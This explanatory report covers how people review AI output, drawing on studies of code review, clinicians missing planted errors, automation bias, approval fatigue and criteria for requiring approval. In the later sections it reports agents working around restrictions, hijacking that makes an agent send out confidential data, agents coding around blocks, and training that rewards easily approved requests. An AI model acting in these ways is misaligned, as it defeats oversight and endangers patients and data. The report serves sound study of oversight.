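At software companies, AI already writes code faster than people can review it. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output of pull requests with AI. The company nearly reached its target in ten months, and the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

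However, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after approval. Perhaps the lost reviews would have caught few serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught those errors instead. The harm may also take longer to appear, or take forms that neither measure records, such as code that nobody understands. The study covers one company and can't distinguish between these explanations.

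Human review is also scarce in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular repositories, 61% of pull requests written by agents had no recorded review and only about 16% showed any human participation, although people may have read some without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were accepted faster than people's in every month studied, but that the share receiving a review was rising. AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

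Reviewers have responded partly by changing what they look for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more. Of those asked, 71% said their reviews now focused more on things like design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This is sensible where tests and tools catch the smaller errors, but in a letter to a patient, a small error such as a misplaced decimal point can be dangerous.

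Organisations disagree about human review. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, forbids it for its agents' code, while guidelines from Debian, a free software project, require it for every change.

### Twenty hours of review in one day

Suppose the clinic's assistant now writes 400 drafts a day, and a nurse needs three minutes to check each one against the patient's record. Checking them all would take 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for two and a half nurses.

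If only one reviewer checks the drafts, working eight hours without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. Patients' messages in one of Seegmiller and colleagues' datasets averaged 83 words. Reading a message of that length and a 200-word draft at 240 words a minute takes 71 seconds, which leaves her one second to open the medicine list, find the warfarin and correct the reply.

The next table again assumes that 2% of drafts contain an error, so there are eight errors a day, and that a three-minute review fixes 60% of them. It also assumes that a 72-second review fixes 20%. The last row uses the signal from the earlier escalation example, which flags a fifth of the drafts. Those drafts contain 60% of the errors.

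| Arrangement | Hours of review | Errors fixed | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 for three minutes each | 20 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Review all 400 for 72 seconds each | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Review a random 160 for three minutes each and send the rest | 8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Review the 80 flagged drafts and 80 others for three minutes each and send the rest | 8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

With one nurse, skimming every reply is the worst option. It beats carefully reviewing 160 randomly chosen replies only if she can fix more than 24% of errors while spending 72 seconds on each reply. A manager may still prefer it because the clinic can say that a nurse approved every reply. Under the other two arrangements, the clinic would have to admit that 240 replies a day go out unread.

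The clinic could instead hold those 240 replies until the nurse has time. By the end of a five-day week, 1,200 patients would be waiting, and she would need another seven and a half days to reach them all, even if no new messages arrived.

### Limiting what enters the queue

Another option is to produce no more than people can review. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) proposes capping output at the smaller of what the AI can produce and what its reviewers can process. For the clinic with one nurse, that is 160 drafts a day. The preprint also proposes banning bulk approval and adding a delay before the approval button works. It is purely theoretical, and its author runs a company that sells AI governance advice. Its stronger claim, that better AI must lead to less autonomous use in high-risk fields, depends on untested assumptions about how quickly reviewers' judgement deteriorates.

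The arithmetic above supports a cap, but it also gives a reason not to rely on one. A cap of 160 drafts leaves 240 patients without a draft, and they still need replies. If a nurse took 157 seconds to write each one, as the Dutch clinicians did, that would add ten and a half hours of work. The cap protects the quality of review, but the clinic still has to find more staff or answer fewer messages. A forced delay is a weaker safeguard, since a nurse can wait it out without reading the draft.

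Removing work that nobody needs is less painful. The New York system could have stopped drafting replies to messages that staff were not going to answer. The clinic could use its pharmacists' forty approved replies wherever they fit, so that the nurse only has to check that the right one was chosen. If approved replies fit half the messages and each check took 30 seconds, the day's review would fall from 20 hours to under 12.

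Organisations can also make the person who uses the AI do more of the checking. Newman and colleagues found that developers considered this one of the most helpful changes, along with more time and support for review from their organisations. The researchers recommend that authors go through an AI review and correct their work before asking a colleague to read it. A patient portal has no equivalent author, because the drafts appear automatically.

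### AI help for the reviewer

A second AI could help the nurse by marking the doubtful passages in each draft. In software, however, Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded developers may be the ones who use AI for review.

Like the automatic fact-checkers, the assistant may share the errors of the system it checks. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In about 45,000 of them, the review came from a different identifiable product. In some of the others, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

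Suppose the nurse reads only the passages the assistant marks and corrects every error in them. If the assistant shares half of the first model's errors and marks all the rest, she fixes four of the day's eight errors, slightly fewer than a full 20-hour review would fix, with much less work. If it shares nine in ten, she fixes fewer than one a day, and most of the drafts that reach patients with errors will be ones the assistant left unmarked.

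An assistant that shows its evidence is safer than one that only gives a verdict. If it puts the patient's medicine list beside the sentence about ibuprofen, the nurse can see herself that the patient takes warfarin, even if both models have missed the interaction between the two drugs.

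## How often do reviewers catch errors, and what helps them?

Putting the medicine list beside the draft helps only if the nurse looks at it and believes it over the draft. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI text effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in an AI's output, and in the trials below, trained people missed many of them. Warnings about particular cases raised accuracy in one of these trials. Most other remedies have conflicting evidence or none.

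### Trained physicians and faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

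Physicians given faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with faulty advice and 90.5% with sound advice.

These averages include three cases in which neither group saw a planted error. If the groups did equally well on those, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases where it appeared. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

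Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A misleading referral letter might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial can't rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a human source and no group worked without AI, so it is weak evidence that physicians defer to machines in particular. But a clinic that relies on a reviewer to stop errors needs someone who can resist wrong information, whatever makes it persuasive. The objection matters more for choosing remedies, because if the source makes no difference, teaching staff about AI will probably help less than giving them a quick way to check the facts. The trial also had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether the 20-hour course helped.

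### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles the invented clinic. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these faulty drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

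Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a physician changed the draft but left the problem in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the content. The physicians' opinions were no better a guide, since 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe.

That study was small, with twenty physicians and four faulty drafts, and people may take less care when no real patient can come to harm. Clinicians seem warier in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. At the New York health system, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after staff improved the instructions to the model (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*).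 Discarding a draft also discards its errors, but this protection will probably weaken as drafts improve and clinicians have less reason to discard or rewrite them.

A one-third catch rate is well below the 60% assumed earlier for a careful nurse, but still above the 12% at which her review broke even. If the clinic's assistant makes eight errors a day, a reviewer who catches a third of them would let more than five reach patients.

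### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

An AI system can also fail after working well for months, for example because of a software fault. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

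Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one in the last block, so participants overrode 58.3% of its errors and went along with the other 41.7%.

Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the decline. Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements did not fall significantly over the four blocks. Afterwards, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

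The "physicians" included 18 final-year students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants also saw no patient and no other test results. The AI's output was one of two labels, not free text. A long text gives a reviewer more to check but also more clues, so the percentages don't carry over directly to the clinic's drafts.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. If the clinic's assistant normally warns about drug interactions in 5% of its drafts and the figure drops to 1% one Monday, a count will reveal the drop, but a nurse who reads the drafts one by one may never notice it.

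### When outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers might correct their trust in an AI if they saw what happened to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with doctors recruited online. The doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw at once whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug from 0 to 100.

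| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug (105 doctors): share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: doctors' rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 doctors): share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: doctors' rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. In both experiments, the doctors rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients labeled "highly sensitive", even though the outcomes contradicted the label.

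The AI probably did not cause all of the error in the second experiment. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no comparison group of doctors working without labels. The doctors also knew only each patient's label and outcome, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so they may have assumed it had.

Even so, the experiments show how experience can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the clinic's assistant wrongly tells patients with slight bleeding to wait a few days. Most will recover, so a nurse who approves the advice will see mainly good outcomes. To notice the error, she would have to compare these patients with similar ones who came in at once, but there won't be any if she always follows the assistant's advice.

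### When a person makes the result worse

Reviewers also sometimes reject accurate AI output or make it worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and in the g-AMIE trial, physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did worse than the AI alone while it worked well, and worse than unaided people once it no longer did.

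The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

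The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, but when the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one team's experiments, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

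If that is right, human review will lower average accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves. This is a serious argument against reviewing everything, but review that lowers average accuracy could still include a correction that prevents a death.

Most of the experiments also asked people to choose between fixed options. When the task was to create open-ended content, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, although this could be due to chance. This result is encouraging for writing with an AI's help, but less relevant to checking a finished draft.

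In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained its answers, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the data were also consistent with no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

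None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study got feedback and still didn't learn that the labels were wrong, but their feedback was hard to learn from because any one patient might have recovered anyway. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help when it is accurate and prompt. For the clinic, that would mean having a pharmacist check a sample of the nurse's approvals each day and tell her which were wrong and why, instead of waiting to see which patients bleed.

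### Invented citations in court

The physicians in these trials were trying to answer correctly, but people who sign court filings sometimes haven't checked the text at all. Language models can invent legal cases, including names and dates. This is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can usually look up whether a case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar, collects court decisions about material invented by AI in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 for 2026 by 10 October, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). Worldwide, American Legal Blogger (2026) reports 1,598 court proceedings by 9 June 2026, of which 496 involved lawyers. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, describes invented citations as a recurring systemic problem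 in the profession.

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)). The suspension was also for other violations, including neglecting clients' cases.

Review also failed in two other legal cases. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge sanctioned two of them but not the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In New Mexico, the state's high court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony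 that ChatGPT had made up (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). Invented testimony is harder to catch than an invented case, because the reviewer has to know or search the trial record.

These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly, and the database leaves out fabrications that no one discovered. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and from judges looking harder. The cases do show that a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer checked the filing, even when checking is easy and the signer risks a fine or suspension. An opposing lawyer also has a reason to look for mistakes in a court filing. A message to a patient usually has no such reader, so a clinic may not find out that its nurse has stopped checking.

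### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing an AI's answer first may pull reviewers toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Three recent studies offer conflicting evidence on this remedy.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI's help. The AI's fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when its answer was right and lowered it by about 21% when its answer was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even against convincing wrong explanations, while medical students deferred more. But everyone, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, which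 favours having reviewers judge first.

In the heart-sound trial, participants who had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they did worse, getting 52.1% right compared with 64.6% for the other group. Many of them had reached the right answer on their own, then changed it after seeing the AI's.

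Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 US physicians with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis of a case with the physician's, then listed and criticised the points on which they agreed and disagreed. Physicians without AI scored 75%, those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

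Nobody had tampered with the AI's advice in Everett and colleagues' trial, and the AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. This may explain why seeing the AI's answer first did no harm there, even if it increases deference, as the Columbia study found. The heart-sound result is harder to explain, because deferring to an AI that is always wrong can only hurt. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Being repeatedly contradicted after committing to an answer may have made this worse. With only 24 people in each group, the reversal may also be partly due to chance.

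Everett and colleagues found that when physicians answered first and pasted their answers into the conversation, the AI tended to repeat them. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Instructing the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not reliably prevent this, but software can prevent it by getting the AI's answer before showing it the physician's.

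Judging first also takes time, so the clinic could reserve it for the few messages that could end in serious harm. The nurse would note "no ibuprofen, ask if she has already taken any" before opening the draft reply to the warfarin patient. The clinic could also use her notes to count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading a draft. On current evidence, the clinic should not rely on this step to catch errors.

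### Warnings about particular cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan by the same team, tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families each rated the recommendation, and the physicians saw the average.

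Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or very small. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure.

The conditions favored the warnings because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would have made too. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, which could be worse than having no light.

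Errors were also very common in the trial, where half the recommendations were faulty. Suppose a warning light turns red for 80% of faulty recommendations and, by mistake, for 10% of good ones. At the trial's error rate, 89% of red lights would mark faulty recommendations. In the clinic, where 2% of drafts are faulty, the light would turn red for about 46 of the day's 400 drafts, and only six or seven of those would contain an error. A nurse who finds nothing wrong with six out of seven flagged drafts may start to ignore the warnings. A clinic should test such warnings at its own error rate before adopting them.

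### Links to sources

Linking each statement to the patient's record helps reviewers find evidence faster, but a link can also reassure a reviewer who never opens it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Both differ from links, but designers had expected them to help.

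Links should work best when reviewers can't avoid seeing the linked source. If court software rejected any citation that did not open a real case, a lawyer could not file an invented one by accident. Similarly, a nurse can see a medicine list displayed beside the draft without clicking. Neither measure would reveal an omission.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff sometimes see fake weapons in the bags they scan, and Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee AI. Software would add known errors to the output and record whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses too many would get a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues do not test the proposal.

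The method's clearest use is to measure the share of errors a reviewer catches, which a clinic otherwise has to guess. Suppose the software adds four faulty drafts a day to the nurse's 160. If she catches eight of the 20 planted errors she sees in a week, her true rate could be between about 19% and 64%. If she catches 40 of 100 over five weeks, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%.

Planting errors might also keep her alert. At an error rate of 2%, she sees about three faulty drafts a day, and adding four planted ones would more than double that number. The software must hold back any planted draft she approves, so that it never reaches a patient. The planted errors must also resemble the assistant's real ones, including omissions, or the clinic will measure how well she finds errors the assistant doesn't make. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance,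 which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

### Limits on session length

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. These proposals are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial showing how long a person can review AI text before missing more errors. Fresh reviewers miss errors too. In the heart-sound trial, participants' performance with the AI fell sharply even though their unaided judgement stayed steady.

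A clinic can use its existing records to find when its reviewers stop checking closely. If a nurse spends 90 seconds on each draft at 9 a.m. and 30 seconds at 4 p.m., yet approves the same share, she has probably stopped checking closely. But some reviewers get faster with practice, so a drop in reading time alone is weak evidence. The clinic could also plant errors in the drafts to see whether her catch rate falls too, and when.

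### Why automation wears away the skill to supervise it

Breaks won't help a reviewer who no longer knows how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Mitchell and colleagues take as their starting point. In her account, an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better or more cheaply, and keeps a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. That person now seldom does the task, and gets less practice the better the machine is, so their skill fades and they lose track of what is happening from moment to moment. But the machine tends to fail in unusual and difficult situations, which call for more skill than the routine work did.

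Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, have tested this idea. AI can mark possible polyps (growths that may turn into cancer) on the screen. An analysis of 43 trials found that doctors detect more polyps with AI than without it, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. In 2025, however, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after doctors in Polish hospitals started using AI in some examinations, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of those they did without it than they had before. Both results can be true, since AI can help while it is on even if doctors do worse when it is off.

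The Polish study was observational. It compared examinations before and after the hospitals introduced AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. It also concerned a visual skill, so it doesn't show whether nurses who approve drafts for a year get worse at answering patients themselves. A clinic could test that by having them answer some messages without drafts and comparing the replies with earlier ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work for another reason, to keep the skill in use.

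New staff are a harder case because they have no skill to preserve. A nurse who has answered thousands of messages about painkillers can notice when a draft fails to ask whether the patient has already taken ibuprofen, but someone who has only approved drafts may never have learned to ask. In the Columbia study, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did, which fits this concern, though the study did not follow anyone over time.

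### Agents and approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues use the term approval fatigue for what happens when an agent keeps asking for permission and its users stop paying close attention. Suppose an agent at the clinic asks a nurse to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 500 would harm a patient. She will see a harmful request about once a week, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

To judge a request properly, a reviewer also has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts instead, treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

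They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to judge and train agents. If tired users approve whatever is smooth and confident, training will favour agents that produce smooth, confident requests, which are even easier to approve without reading. No experiment has yet shown the whole loop, but each step is plausible, so a clinic should not treat a high approval rate as evidence that its agent is safe.

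Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users are asked to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. The comparison does seem weak, but so is some of the evidence on the other side, much of which consists of users' own reports and studies of other kinds of AI use.

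Their most useful proposals reduce the number of approvals. An organisation can require approval only for certain actions. It can also have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. This would help with the agent that removed warfarin from a patient's medicine list and later asked for approval to recommend ibuprofen, because the nurse would see both changes on one screen. *The Supervision Paradox* would ban bulk approval, and presenting changes together differs from that only if the nurse reads them before approving. The clinic can test this by planting an error among the changes.

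## When should a system not act without approval?

Reviewers can read requests properly only if they receive few of them, so an organisation must decide which actions need approval. Writers on clinical AI agree that some actions should need it but seldom specify which. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should increase with autonomy, and calls for autonomy thresholds, escalation rules and minimum conditions for human control.

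Seven conditions count against letting a system act alone, and an organisation can use them to help set its own thresholds. Approval helps only if somebody can check the output. If reviewers would have to approve it on trust, the organisation should leave the task to people or to a tool whose output it can check.

### Seven criteria

1. An error could do severe or irreversible harm. The worse the harm, the fewer errors it takes to outweigh the time that autonomy saves. If the clinic counts a death as a loss of $10 million, a $15 review pays for itself by preventing one death in about 670,000 replies. An assistant that can change warfarin doses fails this criterion, since too high a dose can cause fatal bleeding.

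2. Nobody has agreed what a correct output is. Without a standard, nobody can measure how often the system is wrong, so a good record can't justify letting it act alone. Relins and Birks add that people also dispute what counts as harm. A model that writes reports for the police might call one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" where it would call another's "distressed". Either word could look reasonable in a single report, and the pattern would show only if somebody compared many.

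3. Errors stay hidden until they have done harm. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls the delay between an action and its discovery "the relevant safety variable". Its example is an agent that asks insurers to authorise a patient's treatment. The work looks administrative, but the agent interprets clinical data and submits the result without a clinician reviewing the case, so a mistake is already in an outside system before anyone looks. The patient may hear of it only when the insurer refuses to pay.

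4. Nobody has the time or means to undo the error. Liu and Liu want human control at points where stepping in can still change the outcome. They work through the example of a machine that repositions a patient, and conclude that failing their tests of recoverability should lead to restriction, redesign or refusal. A nurse who sees the patient slipping but can't stop the machine in time doesn't make it safer.

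5. The system doesn't stop or escalate when it is unsure. Without case-by-case approval, a difficult case reaches a person in time only if the system escalates it, which the small models that Zheng and colleagues tested often failed to do. A system that works around a restriction is worse still. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

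6. Outsiders can try to manipulate the system. An error rate from ordinary use assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to cause errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe "hijacking", in which an outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information. An agent that reads a clinic's incoming email and can also send patients' records fails this criterion, because anybody who finds one email that works can send it again.

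7. Nobody answers for the result. Somebody has to investigate errors, compensate the people they harm and switch the system off if necessary. The American Medical Association (AMA) published its views in October 2026 on which parties should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. A draft law in Utah would make a company answer as a healthcare provider for its AI, without shelter from malpractice claims (Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026)). A clinic fails this criterion if its supplier's contract disclaims responsibility for medical use while the clinic tells injured patients that the software made the decision.

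### Which criteria are decisive

The severity of possible harm mainly determines how much the other criteria matter, since a program that recommends films could fail all of them and do little damage. Severity alone does not decide whether a system needs approval, and some cars brake in an emergency without the driver's approval, although braking wrongly at speed could kill somebody. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* similarly treats autonomy and impact as separate scales. Equally autonomous tools could write a summary for office use and an explanation of a drug trial for people deciding whether to join, but the explanation needs much stricter control.

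Organisations can offset four of the other criteria, though they need evidence that each remedy works:

- Clinicians who disagree about the best reply may still agree on which replies are dangerous, and can measure how often those occur.
- Staff can look for hidden errors, for example by phoning a sample of patients the next morning, provided the harm takes longer than a night to develop.
- If an action is hard to undo, software can delay it or limit its size.
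- If a model doesn't recognise its own uncertainty, a fixed rule can escalate for it, such as one that sends every painkiller question from a patient on warfarin to a nurse.

Three conditions seem decisive whenever severe harm is possible. One is that the system works around its restrictions. The organisation then can't depend on most of the remedies above, because they are restrictions too.

A system should also not act without approval when an outsider can trigger a severe action. Attackers look for the rare input that works, so a low average error rate offers little protection. The organisation can remove the problem by ensuring that a system exposed to outsiders' input cannot take severe actions. For example, an agent that reads outside email should be unable to send patients' records.

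Finally, a system should not act without approval when nobody is accountable for the result. No technical measure makes up for this, but an organisation can sometimes fix it quickly by naming someone with the authority to stop the system and the duty to deal with its mistakes.

Several criteria together can also be reason enough to require approval, even if an organisation could offset each one alone. The clinic could tolerate a hidden error that staff can reverse a month later, or an irreversible one that they anticipate. If an error is severe, hidden and irreversible, only the system's own accuracy protects the patient.

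### Why "high stakes" is hard to fix in advance

Many policies require extra scrutiny only for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on where an output goes within an organisation, not on the tool that produced it. In their example, a summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it. Software that sorts incoming crime reports may also look routine, but it could consistently give low priority to a crime that mostly affects one part of the population.

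The same thing could happen at the clinic. Suppose an AI summarises phone calls for billing, and one summary leaves out that the patient takes warfarin. Nobody is harmed until an emergency doctor reads it eight months later while deciding how to treat her. If the clinic produces 50,000 summaries a year and one in 1,000 later informs a grave decision, 50 are high-stakes from the start, but nobody can tell which ones in advance. If 2% of summaries contain errors, about one grave decision a year would rest on a faulty summary.

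Relins and Birks also argue that many low-stakes uses together may affect an organisation more than one high-stakes use. If every officer drafts reports with AI, the AI shapes what the force knows in a way that is hard to audit. They suggest treating the whole of policing as high-stakes.

Other writers think fixed categories can work. *Risk Stratified Governance for Clinical LLM Use* describes a 2026 framework from *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* that sorts medical uses of language models into low, moderate, high and critical risk, with more oversight at each level. Some sorting seems unavoidable, because a clinic that treated every output as critical would overload its reviewers and weaken the checks on outputs that are critical. But the category should apply to a particular use of a text, and change when someone uses the text for something riskier. The clinic could leave its billing summaries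 unreviewed, but label them unreviewed and tell doctors to check the original record before relying on one. This only reduces the problem, because a busy doctor may miss the label.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which part of a program runs next, then which tools to use and how, and then whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

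At the top level of autonomy, an agent can write and run any code, so developers no longer decide which functions exist. At lower levels, they can, for example, block an agent from communicating with outsiders. A top-level agent may write code that gets around such a block in a way the developers didn't foresee. It may also combine individually safe steps into something harmful. A good record offers limited reassurance, since the agent can do things that people haven't tested.

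Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They argue that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities, which some hope could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change.

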